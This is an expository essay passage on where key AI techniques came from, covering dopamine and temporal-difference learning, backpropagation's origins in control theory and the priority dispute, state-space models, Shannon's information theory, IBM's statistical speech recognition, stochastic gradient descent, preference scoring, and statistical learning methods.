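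Neuroscience in the narrow sense contributed little to the algorithm. Sutton and Barto knew of some work on nerve cells and considered whether their rules were biologically plausible, but detailed data on how brains carry out conditioning did not yet exist. Hassabis and colleagues can count the algorithm as a contribution from neuroscience because they define neuroscience to include psychology.

### The dopamine findings

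The best-known biological evidence came later, in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the activity of dopamine-releasing brain cells in monkeys resembles the prediction error. If an animal has fully learned that a cue predicts juice worth 1, the cue has a value of 1, and the error when the juice arrives is 1 − 1 = 0. Juice without a cue gives an error of +1, and a cue without the juice gives −1. Similarly, the dopamine cells fired strongly at unexpected juice, hardly reacted to juice that a cue had predicted, and fired below their usual rate when predicted juice failed to come.

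In this case engineers had the theory first, and it helped neuroscientists interpret recordings. The theory fits the recordings, but not completely. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) notes more recent evidence that dopamine signals vary between brain regions and carry more than one prediction error.

A match of this kind can still help AI researchers, even though it doesn't make neuroscience the origin of the idea. Gershman calls this convergence, and argues that if engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least for building humanlike intelligence. Hassabis and colleagues similarly list validation as one of two benefits of neuroscience, and suggest that it can help a laboratory decide which methods deserve more effort.

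### The case for a larger debt

Hassabis and colleagues, who all worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, argue that AI researchers have often taken ideas from neuroscience without saying so. Several of their examples come from DeepMind systems, so they know first-hand what inspired the work, but they also have an interest in the conclusion.

Hassabis and colleagues' strongest example is experience replay. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games from pixels, stored some of its experiences and trained on them later. Successive moments in a game are so alike that learning from them in order makes training unstable. Hassabis and colleagues attribute the method to a theory about two memory systems in mammals. The hippocampus records a new event after a single exposure, then replays it during sleep or rest so that the neocortex can learn it gradually. They call the network's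 store of experiences "a very primitive hippocampus". But theorists had proposed the two systems partly to solve a problem in artificial neural networks, which tend to forget one task when they learn another. The idea therefore seems to have gone from neural networks to neuroscience and back.

A second DeepMind method, elastic weight consolidation, is meant to reduce the same forgetting. After a network has learned one task, the method identifies the weights that mattered most and makes them harder to change. It was inspired by findings about individual connections between nerve cells. Some connections grow when an animal learns a task and stay enlarged for months, and when experimenters reversed the growth, the animals forgot the task. This borrowing is more specific than the perceptron's from Hebb, since the algorithm imitates a particular mechanism. It is also more recent than the cat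 recordings, so not all the ideas borrowed from neuroscience are decades old.

Hassabis and colleagues concede that neuroscience has "rarely involved a simple transfer of full-fledged solutions". Zador and colleagues make a stronger claim in their report on a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers, which the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. They attribute AI's major leaps to neuroscience and describe each as a specific insight from a specific finding, which engineers then turned into an algorithm. They included dopamine among these leaps in an earlier draft, from April 2026, while acknowledging that Sutton and Barto had worked out the same signal independently, but left dopamine out of the October draft.

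The weakest item still on the list is attention, the operation a transformer uses to calculate how strongly each word in a text bears on the others. Zador and colleagues connect it to the way the cortex gives more processing to relevant inputs, though earlier, in the 2022 paper, they said only that attention in the brain loosely inspired such networks. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, disputes even the resemblance. Attention in a transformer does not depend on expectation or deliberate control, as it does in people, and it multiplies two sets of unit activities together, which would be difficult for nerve cells. Transformers also dropped the recurrent connections, which feed a network's signals back into it, that had made earlier language networks more like brains. This dispute matters more than the others because today's language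 models are transformers.

Gershman concludes more broadly that ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction", from engineering and mathematics to neuroscience. For example, neuroscientists took theories of efficient coding from information theory and models of memory from statistical physics. He argues that researchers cannot find a computational principle in neural recordings unless they already know what kind of structure to look for. James DiCarlo described a similar history at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024). Anatomists had spent decades mapping the connections between visual areas in monkeys, but their work did not explain how those areas process an image. Around 2013 his group used AI tools to train networks to recognise objects, and he considers the resulting models the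 best current hypotheses about that part of the brain.

"Mostly" is a judgement, because Gershman examined only two of the standard cases in detail and did not count ideas moving each way. Historical claims like these need dated evidence of what the inventors had read and whether the biological finding came before the algorithm. They also need evidence that the borrowed feature made the method work, which engineers can test by removing the feature and measuring how much performance drops. Experience replay does well on this test if Hassabis and colleagues are right that it was critical to the deep Q-network. For attention, documents linking cortical findings to the transformer would strengthen the case for neuroscience's influence, but a similarity in name or purpose would not.

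### Whether AI still needs neuroscience

Neuroscience's past contributions do not settle whether it will help again. At the National Academies workshop in March 2024, Ankit Patel, a neuroscientist and engineer at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University, argued that building powerful AI no longer requires insights from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. He cited *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which Sutton warned that building human knowledge into AI can hold it back. Patel wanted funders to be sceptical of proposals to advance AI through brain experiments and to hold them to a higher standard.

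Zador and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in 2022, although they agreed that exchange between the fields had become much less common and often relied on old findings. They saw a missed opportunity and called for more researchers trained in both. The decline could mean that neuroscience has little left to offer, or that too few people can recognise what it offers. Funders could learn more by comparing the work of jointly trained researchers with that of similar teams of engineers on the same budget.

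In the 2026 workshop report, Zador and colleagues make more specific predictions. They think more scale alone is unlikely to fix three weaknesses in AI: dealing with the physical world, learning continuously after training, and using energy and data efficiently. They propose remedies such as several memory systems that learn at different speeds, and chips whose units compute only when a signal arrives. Some of the underlying ideas are explicitly conjectures. For instance, in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the workshop's longer original report, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body.

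The report compares the energy used to train a leading language model, about 50 gigawatt-hours, with the human brain's power use of about 20 watts. The training energy would run one brain for roughly 285,000 years. But the comparison leaves out evolution, which the report itself likens to countless rounds of training, and the fact that a company can copy a trained model for millions of users. The gap shows that efficient computation is physically possible, but not that engineers need to study brains to achieve it.

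The researchers' proposed tests have a similar limitation. A machine passes the 2022 paper's embodied Turing test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from an animal's, such as a beaver's when it builds a dam. Engineers might pass the test with a standard network and more data, which would be evidence against the need for neuroscience. According to the workshop report, a coarse simulation of the mouse brain, with about 70 million nerve cells, will be feasible within five years. Building one would be an achievement for neuroscience, but it would be an AI advance only if it led to a better method.

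A more direct test would be to add a mechanism taken from the brain to a strong AI system and compare it with the original, using the same data and training compute. A large improvement that lasted as the systems grew would support the neuroscience programme, particularly if its advocates had named the mechanism in advance. So far the general trend favours Patel, since even the workshop report accepts that leading models are improving rapidly and that scaling may continue to produce gains. But Patel made an exception for learning from few examples, which people still do better than the models he had in mind. He thought studying how the brain does this could lead to more efficient algorithms.

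## What did control theory and numerical mathematics contribute?

Control theory is the engineering study of how to steer a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, towards a goal. Numerical mathematics is the study of how to calculate accurately and efficiently on computers. Researchers in both fields worked out the core of backpropagation, the method now used to train almost every neural network, well before anyone applied it to neural networks. Control theory also supplied dynamic programming, the basis of reinforcement learning, and the state-space equations used in some recent language models.

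### The chain rule applied backwards

To improve a network, a training program calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. That rate of change is the weight's gradient. Backpropagation finds the gradients with the chain rule of calculus. If one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, multiplying the two rates of change gives the rate at which the third changes with the first.

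A small example is a chain with one input, one hidden unit and one output, in which each unit passes on its total unchanged. The input is 1, the first weight is 2, the second weight is 3 and the target is 5. The error is the squared difference between the output and the target.

| Pass | Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Hidden unit | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Forward | Output | 3 × 2 | 6 |
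| Forward | Error | (6 − 5)² | 1 |
| Backward | Rate at which the error changes with the output | 2 × (6 − 5) | 2 |
| Backward | Gradient of the second weight | 2 × hidden unit's value of 2 | 4 |
| Backward | Rate at which the error changes with the hidden unit | 2 × second weight of 3 | 6 |
| Backward | Gradient of the first weight | 6 × input of 1 | 6 |

Both gradients are positive, so both weights should fall. If the program subtracts a hundredth of each gradient from its weight, the weights become 1.94 and 2.96, the output drops to about 5.74, and the error drops from 1 to about 0.55.

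Working backwards takes little computation because each layer reuses the result from the layer after it. If a unit feeds several others, the program adds up its effects through all of them. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million extra runs for a million weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains that the backward method takes only a small multiple of the work of the original calculation, however many weights there are. For a calculation made of additions and multiplications, it takes about three times as many multiplications. It also needs more memory, because the program has to keep the values from the forward pass. In the example, it needed the hidden unit's value to find the second gradient.

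In a real network, the backward pass also multiplies by the slope of each unit's response, or how much the unit's output changes with its total input. This was a serious obstacle in the 1960s. A unit that switches abruptly from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, so no signal gets back through it. Rosenblatt's perceptron had units like this. In 1962 he used the phrase "back-propagating error-correction" for a rule of thumb that guessed at corrections for the hidden units. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single layer by following gradients, but they also used sharp thresholds when they tried to add a second. Widrow later said they "would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop", in an interview quoted in Liu's history of the method, which draws on the inventors' recollections.

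### Flight paths and rounding errors

Aeronautical engineers had a version of the backward pass by then. Henry Kelley, who worked at Grumman Aircraft, published a gradient method for flight paths in 1960, and Arthur Bryson published related work in 1961. Their problem was to choose the controls at every moment of a flight so that the whole flight went as well as possible. Suppose the state of the aircraft (its position and velocity) at step t is x_t, the control setting is u_t, and the next state is f(x_t, u_t). If the cost depends only on how the flight ends, then

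λ_t = λ_(t+1) × ∂f/∂x_t

where λ_t is how much a small change in the state at step t would change the final cost. The engineer starts from the end of the flight and works back to the beginning. With layers in place of moments and weights in place of control settings, this is backpropagation. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, showed that one can write the training of a network as a standard control problem. He had derived the same formulas from the chain rule in 1962.

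Kelley and Bryson therefore had the backward recursion and a practical use for it, but they weren't trying to make a machine learn from examples. Their formulas suited a process in which each state depends only on the one before, whereas a value in a general calculation can depend on any earlier values.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, covered the general case in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. In the example above, if the computer had rounded the hidden unit's value from 2 to 2.01, the output would have been off by 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The multiplier 3 is a derivative, and Linnainmaa's method computed all such multipliers in one backward sweep. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits him with the first explicit and efficient description of backpropagation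 for arbitrary networks, though the thesis did not mention neural networks.

Linnainmaa had few readers at first, as he wrote his thesis in Finnish and published some of the results in English only in 1976. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and got little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. By then Griewank had rediscovered the method himself, and he lists others who had reached it from chemical engineering, circuit design and the study of compilers. Given so many separate discoveries, the algorithm was probably bound to turn up wherever someone needed to know how one result depended on many inputs.

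### The method reaches neural networks

Paul Werbos did have neural networks in mind when he developed the method as a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s. By his own account, he got the idea by translating into mathematics Freud's proposal that if A causes B, an emotional charge on B flows back to A in proportion to the strength of the link.

In a 1993 interview quoted by Liu, Werbos said that his committee first doubted the method would work and later called it too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He named Larry Ho as one of the sceptics. Ho and Bryson had written a 1969 control theory textbook, which *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) cites as one of its sources on control theorists' understanding of the method. Werbos was giving his side of a dispute twenty years later, but if he remembered correctly, an expert on the control version did not see its value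 for neural networks.

Werbos finally got his doctorate in 1974 by using backpropagation to fit a forecasting model of nationalism. He had a general algorithm, a proof and a plan to apply the algorithm to neural networks, but he had not demonstrated it on one. As he wrote in *Using Adaptive Dynamic Programming to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, the thesis applied backpropagation to other kinds of system. He published a neural network application in 1982.

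That same year David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered the method by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule for a single layer to hidden units with a smooth response. He explained it to Hinton, who told him it wouldn't work. One of Hinton's objections was that training would get stuck at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. Hinton spent more than a year on Boltzmann machines before he returned to backpropagation in what he called a moment of desperation. He wrote the program over a weekend.

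The best-known experiment in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) used back-propagation to train a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each and the same structure. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed a person's nationality, age or parents. The two trees contained 104 of these facts. After 1,500 passes through 100 of them, the network answered the other four correctly.

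Four test questions are weak evidence of generalisation, but the hidden units were more convincing. One distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had programmed the network to use these features. Most of the units ignored nationality, so what the network learned about one family helped it with the other. Earlier researchers had wanted hidden units to learn features like these, but the Boltzmann machine could do it only very slowly. Terrence Sejnowski, who had co-invented that machine, found backpropagation about ten times faster.

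### The priority dispute

None of the *Nature* paper's four references is to control theory, Linnainmaa or Werbos, though the paper does say that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently discovered variants of the method. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, complained of misleading accounts of the history and traced backpropagation to the control theorists of the early 1960s. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, he also objected to a 2015 review in which LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton cited their own papers on backpropagation but not its inventors.

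The argument over who invented backpropagation resumed in 2020, after the Honda Prize's press release credited Hinton. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports both sides. Schmidhuber wrote that people must stop crediting the wrong inventors. Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented it. He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the 1986 paper left out earlier inventors because its authors did not know the history. Hinton claimed only to have clearly demonstrated that the method could learn interesting internal representations.

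Schmidhuber and Hinton agree on most of the facts. Schmidhuber's survey also credits the 1986 paper with showing by experiment that useful internal representations can emerge. His stronger complaint concerns what happened afterwards, because he holds that researchers who reinvent something must say so once they find out, and that whoever popularises a method deserves credit only for popularising it. This seems right as a rule for citations. Hinton's reply explains the omissions of 1986, but not those Schmidhuber found in 2015.

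Liu instead credits Werbos, arguing that he was early and that neural network researchers took up his work after 1982. The second claim is doubtful, because Rumelhart said he had not known of Werbos, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* reports that Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker found it. Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's version only after making its own discovery.

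What changed in 1986 matters more here than who was first, because an advance has to alter what learning systems can do. The algorithm had existed in general form since 1970 without doing that, and the demonstration persuaded people to use it. By this standard, the advance was the algorithm together with smooth units and evidence that the combination learned something useful. People working on neural networks contributed the units and the evidence.

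The family-tree demonstration did not have to wait for faster computers. Its network had only 576 connections, not counting thresholds. At about six arithmetic operations per connection for each example, 1,500 passes through 100 examples take roughly half a billion operations. The fastest machines of the late 1960s could do a million operations a second, so they would have finished in about nine minutes. Larger applications did have to wait for better hardware, and Marvin Minsky, who knew of Werbos's idea, said in a 1991 interview that the machines of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it.

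The transfer lag was 26 years from Kelley's paper to the *Nature* paper, or 29 years to LeCun's postcode reader. "Transfer" applies only loosely, because the idea originated in control theory but Rumelhart did not get it from control theorists. Knowing about the algorithm also would not have been enough to forecast its effect. Hinton, one of the people in the world best placed to judge it, at first thought it uninteresting.

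### Dynamic programming

Control theory's influence on reinforcement learning is easier to document. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way to plan a sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end. Suppose a driver can go from A to the destination through B or C. The road from A to B takes two hours and the road from A to C takes four, but B is seven hours from the destination and C only three. The driver starts with the times from B and C to the destination, then adds the time to reach each from A. The totals are 2 + 7 = 9 hours through B and 4 + 3 = 7 through C, so the driver chooses C even though B is closer to A.

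The savings grow quickly. A trip with ten stages and three possible towns at each has 3 to the power 10, or 59,049, routes. A driver who works backwards needs fewer than a hundred additions, because the best route from each town has to be found only once. Backpropagation saves work in a similar way. In the notation of temporal-difference learning, Bellman's rule is

V(s) = max [r + γV(s′)]

where V(s) is now the most future reward obtainable from situation s, and the maximum is over the available actions.

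To use the equation directly, a planner has to know where every action leads and keep a value for every situation. Neither is feasible for a game such as Go, which has far too many positions. Reinforcement learning researchers kept the equation but estimated the values from experience, as in temporal-difference learning, and later used neural networks to estimate values for positions the program had never seen. Werbos, who was working on the same problem, wrote that he had needed backpropagation for an approximate form of dynamic programming, so the two ideas from control theory were connected in his work from the start.

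### State-space models

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published work on estimating the hidden state of a system, such as the position and velocity of a spacecraft, from noisy measurements. State-space models of the kind he used have the recurrence

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. The matrix A determines how the old state carries over, B how the input enters, and C how the state produces the output. For a spacecraft, engineers can get A and B from the laws of motion. In a language model, x_t represents the current word or piece of a word and h_t is a running summary of the text so far. No physical law gives the matrices, so the model has to learn them.

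The first difficulty was retaining information over many steps. If the state is a single number and A is 0.9, only 0.003% of an input's effect remains after 100 steps. If A is 1.1, the effect grows nearly 14,000-fold. S4, a 2021 model, gave A a structure that preserved information over thousands of steps, and learned from data by backpropagation. It did well on long signals such as audio, but less well on language.

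The remaining trouble was that A, B and C were the same at every step. A text might give a name and follow it with 20 words of filler. With a fixed decay of 0.9, only 12% of the name's effect is left at the end, and the filler has been added to the state with the same weight as the name. Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023) introduced a selection mechanism, which lets the current input control what the model stores. In the later version that *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes, the update is essentially

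h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t x_t

where the decay a_t, between 0 and 1, and the input weight b_t both depend on the current input. The model can learn to set a_t to 0.999 and b_t to nearly zero for filler, which preserves 98% of the name's effect over 20 words. It can also set a_t close to zero when the subject changes.

The appeal is mainly that long texts take less computation. A transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. *Mamba* needs only twice the computation, and Gu and Dao reported that it matched or beat strong transformers in several domains. But a state of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, and attention is better at looking up an exact phrase, so developers have built hybrids with both kinds of layer. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites three from NVIDIA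 in 2025 (Nemotron-H, Nemotron Nano 2 and Nemotron 3 Nano), and *HydraHead* (2026) cites a larger one from 2026, Nemotron 3 Super.

These models use a form of equation that control theory developed more than sixty years earlier. They do not use Kalman's most famous result, the filter that corrects an estimate as each noisy measurement arrives. The change that made the equations work for language had a precedent within machine learning, where recurrent networks had used input-dependent gates to control their memory since the 1990s.

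## What did statistics and information theory contribute?

Transformers and state-space models have different architectures, but developers train both to predict the next word or piece of a word. This objective goes back to information theory, the mathematical study of how to send messages efficiently and reliably. Statistics contributed the usual way of adjusting a network's weights and a formula for learning from people's preferences.

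### Predicting the next symbol

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how far a message could be shortened. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he treated text as a random process in which the probability of each symbol depends on the symbols before it. He made samples of such text by hand. To get realistic pairs of letters, he picked a letter from a book, opened another page, read on until that letter appeared, and copied the letter after it. The samples looked more like English as he used more context. One sample, based only on word-pair frequencies, included the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

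Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured how predictable English is. A volunteer guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the right answer after each guess. In one passage, the volunteer got 89 of 129 characters right. Shannon used results like these to estimate the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits, or bits, that the best possible code needs per letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.7 bits. Knowing how common each letter is reduces it to 4.14, and knowing the previous letter as well reduces it to 3.56. For readers who had seen the previous 100 characters, Shannon estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, though his samples were small.

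Developers score language models in a closely related way. If a model gave probability p to the word that came next, its penalty is −log₂ p bits. For example, if the model has read "The cat sat" and the text continues "on the mat", p is the probability it gave to "on". The average penalty over a text is called the cross-entropy.

| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
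| on | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| mat | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| Average | | 1.55 |

Training changes the weights to lower this average. If the probability of "mat" doubles to 0.2, its penalty falls by one bit and the average falls to 1.21. Over a long enough text, no model can get its average below the entropy of the language, so Shannon's experiment also estimated the lowest average a model could reach.

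Shannon was measuring English and did not propose to train a machine this way. Information theory supplied the objective, but the systems trained on it came later, from outside the field. Hinton told Mitchell that his 1986 family-tree network already worked like a large language model, because it predicted the last symbol of a fact from the first two.

### Speech recognition at IBM

Shannon's ideas first changed what computers could do with language at IBM. The company was worried that computers would soon be so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and speech recognition promised to use a lot of computing power. Frederick Jelinek took over its speech group in 1972. As Jelinek (2009) recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, he and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, so they immediately saw speech as a message sent through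 a noisy channel. The speaker's words go in, a sound comes out, and the computer has to work out the most likely words:

Ŵ = the word string W with the largest P(A|W) × P(W)

Here A is the recorded sound, P(A|W) is the probability that the words W would produce that sound, and P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words. Suppose the recording fits "I scream" slightly better than "ice cream", with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. If "ice cream" is 20 times as common in the relevant kind of text, its value of P(A|W) × P(W) is 15 times as large, so the computer chooses "ice cream".

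The group used hidden Markov models for the sounds. Such a model moves through a series of unobserved states, with a fixed probability for each move, and produces an observable signal as it goes. In IBM's system, the states corresponded to parts of a word's pronunciation, and the signal was a sequence of symbols, one of 200 for each hundredth of a second of sound.

The group calculated P(W) by estimating the probability of each word from the two words before it, using counts of three-word sequences in a collection of text. Many valid sequences never appeared there, and a probability of zero would have made them impossible to recognise. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of word pairs and single words. With weights of 0.6 for three-word sequences, 0.3 for pairs and 0.1 for single words, a word that never followed the previous two, but followed the last one 2% of the time and makes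 up 0.1% of all words, gets a probability of 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061.

By 1984 the system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and could transcribe sentences read aloud with pauses between words. That is a transfer lag of 36 years from Shannon's first paper. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, says the group's largest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had made machine-readable while defending itself against antitrust actions.

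Most experts had expected this approach to fail. The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote in 1969 that the probability of a sentence was "an entirely useless" notion, and most experts in language processing and AI agreed, according to Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*. Also in 1969, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories called for a halt to speech recognition research. He thought computers would first need a native speaker's linguistic expertise, according to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019). In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure that the method "could not possibly be useful".

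IBM's main rivals in the 1970s were teams funded by ARPA, the US defence research agency, and most of them relied on sound templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek judged Dragon, which also used hidden Markov models, to be the best ARPA system. Jim and Janet Baker built it as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, so the method did not depend on IBM alone. By about 1992, according to Communications of the ACM, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure. When Eugene Charniak won a lifetime award for his work in computational linguistics, Brown University (2011) reported that he admitted he and many others had taken a "false track" by basing their mathematics on logic.

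Jelinek joked that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist, but he had once tried to become one himself. His group rejected writing grammar rules by hand, yet it kept looking for ways to use grammar. In 1987 it commissioned a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked by hand. It wanted native speakers to do the marking and cared more about quantity than expert accuracy.

This was a strong form of borrowing because the engineers brought a complete formalism that their own discipline had developed. IBM did not class the work as AI, so anyone following only AI research could easily have missed it.

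### Learning from noisy measurements

When a network is trained to predict the next word, backpropagation computes which way to change each weight to improve the predictions. With a million training examples, finding the exact gradient takes a million backward passes before any weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example, or a small batch, for each change.

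The method goes back to a problem in experimental statistics. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the level of some treatment that produces a chosen average response, when each experiment gives only a noisy answer. Their rule is

x_(n+1) = x_n + a_n(α − y_n)

where x_n is the level tried in experiment n, y_n is the response, α is the target and a_n is a step size that shrinks over time. Suppose a researcher wants the dose to which half of all animals respond, so α is 0.5, and uses step sizes of 4/n. The first animal gets a dose of 10 and responds, which counts as 1, so the next dose is 10 + 4 × (0.5 − 1) = 8. The second animal doesn't respond, so the dose rises to 8 + 2 × 0.5 = 9. The third responds, and the dose falls to about 8.3.

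The steps have to shrink at the right rate. If they shrink too fast, the search can stop short of the answer, and if they shrink too slowly, the noise never dies away. Step sizes proportional to 1/n satisfy both conditions. To get stochastic gradient descent, replace the response with the gradient from a random example and set the target to zero:

w_(n+1) = w_n − a_n g_n

where w is a weight and g is its gradient for that example. Robbins and Monro even suggested averaging several observations before each step, as developers now do with batches.

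Their proof covers much simpler problems than training a neural network. It assumes a single unknown quantity and an average response that rises steadily through the target, whereas a network has many weights and its error can have many low points. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) points out that they also didn't present the rule as a way to follow a gradient. Machine learning researchers had to find out by experiment that the rule worked for networks.

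*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, traces stochastic gradient methods in pattern recognition back to the perceptron, but says they became the default only in the early 2000s. Before that, researchers had repeatedly dropped them for methods that look for the best solution overall, such as linear programming. A forecaster in 1990 could have known stochastic gradient methods well and still not expected them to become the default.

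### Scores from comparisons

A model trained only to predict text will imitate bad answers as readily as good ones. Developers therefore also train chatbots on human preferences. People find it hard to give an answer a consistent mark out of ten, but fairly easy to say which of two answers is better. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that turns such comparisons into scores. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

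P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

In preference training, a neural network called a reward model calculates the scores. Its training uses the same logarithmic penalty as next-word prediction. If the network scores answer A one point above answer B, the penalty is 0.45 bits when the person prefers A and 1.89 bits when the person prefers B. Once the reward model predicts people's choices well, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

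The formula is limited by its assumption that each answer has a single score. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit their choices. The preferences of two groups with opposite tastes can also cancel out, giving two answers equal scores even though hardly anyone is indifferent between them.

The curve also appears outside statistics. In a Boltzmann machine at a temperature of 1, it gives the probability that a unit turns on, with an energy gap in place of the score gap. Statistics is still the better label for this idea's origin because of the curve's use in analysing human comparisons.

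### Support vector machines and random forests

From about 1990 to 2010, the leading machine learning methods had strong links to statistics. Vladimir Vapnik had worked out limits on how many mistakes a classifier would make on new examples, given its "capacity", roughly the variety of patterns it can fit. This theory led to the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, called the support vectors.

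Adding products of the inputs as extra features makes a flat boundary far more flexible. For example, a perceptron given only two on-off inputs can't detect when exactly one of them is on. With their product as a third feature, it can use the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

The statistician Leo Breiman developed the random forest, which combines the votes of a hundred or so decision trees. Each question in a tree must use variables from a small, randomly chosen set. If three trees each make mistakes 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. Real trees make related mistakes, but the random choice of variables makes those mistakes less related.

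Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, compared several methods on handwritten digits from postcodes. A single tree misclassified 17.1% of the test digits, a random forest 6.2%, a neural network designed for the task 5.1%, and a support vector machine 4.1%. On four other datasets, his forest beat all 18 methods from an earlier comparison. Breiman was testing his own invention, but others found these methods useful too. According to Mitchell, decision tree learning was probably among the most widely used commercial approaches by 2010, while neural networks had become scarce in machine learning research by 2012.

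### One field or two?

Whether these methods came from outside depends on whether statistics was a separate field from machine learning. Breiman described two cultures, the first made up of people who assume that a particular random process generated the data and estimate its parameters. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and judge a method by how well it predicts new data. He guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first. The second had grown up since the mid-1980s among "young computer scientists, physicists and engineers plus a few aging statisticians".

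Breiman came to the second culture through thirteen years of consulting after he left the university. In one project, he built a decision tree that detected chlorine in chemical samples with 95% accuracy. A prominent statistician's first question about the method was "What's the model for the data?"

In *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) agrees that people trained in the two fields approach data differently, but he regards machine learning as entirely part of both statistics and computer science. He also objects that Breiman judged statistical models by an unrealistic standard, since statisticians rarely believe their models describe how the data really arose.

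The choice has a large effect on any count of outside advances:

| Advance | Source | If statistics is separate | If statistics is part of machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-symbol prediction | Information theory | Outside | Outside |
| Statistical speech recognition | Information theory | Outside | Outside |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Statistics | Outside | Inside |
| Preference scores | Statistics | Outside | Inside |
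| Random forests | Statistics and machine learning | Outside | Inside |
| Support vector machines | Statistical learning theory | Inside | Inside |

The outside share falls from five in six to two in six, although the history is the same. The table itself also involves judgement calls. Breiman credits support vector machines to machine learning, but someone else could credit them to statistics, and earlier versions of the random forest's central idea appeared in the late 1990s.

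Breiman's account fits the 1980s better, and Kass's fits the period after the two fields merged. The first four advances in the table are older than machine learning as an organised field, so they are best labelled by source discipline. Random forests and support vector machines developed during the merger, so it would be hard to call either a surprise from outside. Forecasters mainly need to know whether machine learning researchers were reading statistics at the time, which citation counts can partly measure.

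### Did statistical theory discourage large networks?

One objection to giving statistics so much credit is that its theory was a poor guide to the most important development that followed, the great success of very large networks. Statisticians had long warned against models with too many adjustable numbers. A curve with ten of them can pass exactly through ten points, measurement errors included, and then miss the eleventh badly. Breiman quotes a well-regarded 1972 book on pattern recognition that said features "must be relatively few in number". Limits on error based on capacity seemed to support this advice. For a network with far more weights than training examples, these limits often allow an error rate of 100%, so they give no reason to expect the network to work.

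The main reply is that these limits guarantee a maximum error and don't forecast the actual one. An error guaranteed to be no more than 100% could turn out to be 1%. Some of the theory was also more favorable to models with many features. Vapnik proved that a support vector machine's expected error is no more than the expected number of support vectors divided by one less than the number of examples. With 1,001 examples and an average of 50 support vectors, the limit is 5%, whether the machine uses 30 features or the roughly 40,000 that Breiman calculated for products of up to four inputs. By 2001 Breiman was writing that having many dimensions "can be a blessing".

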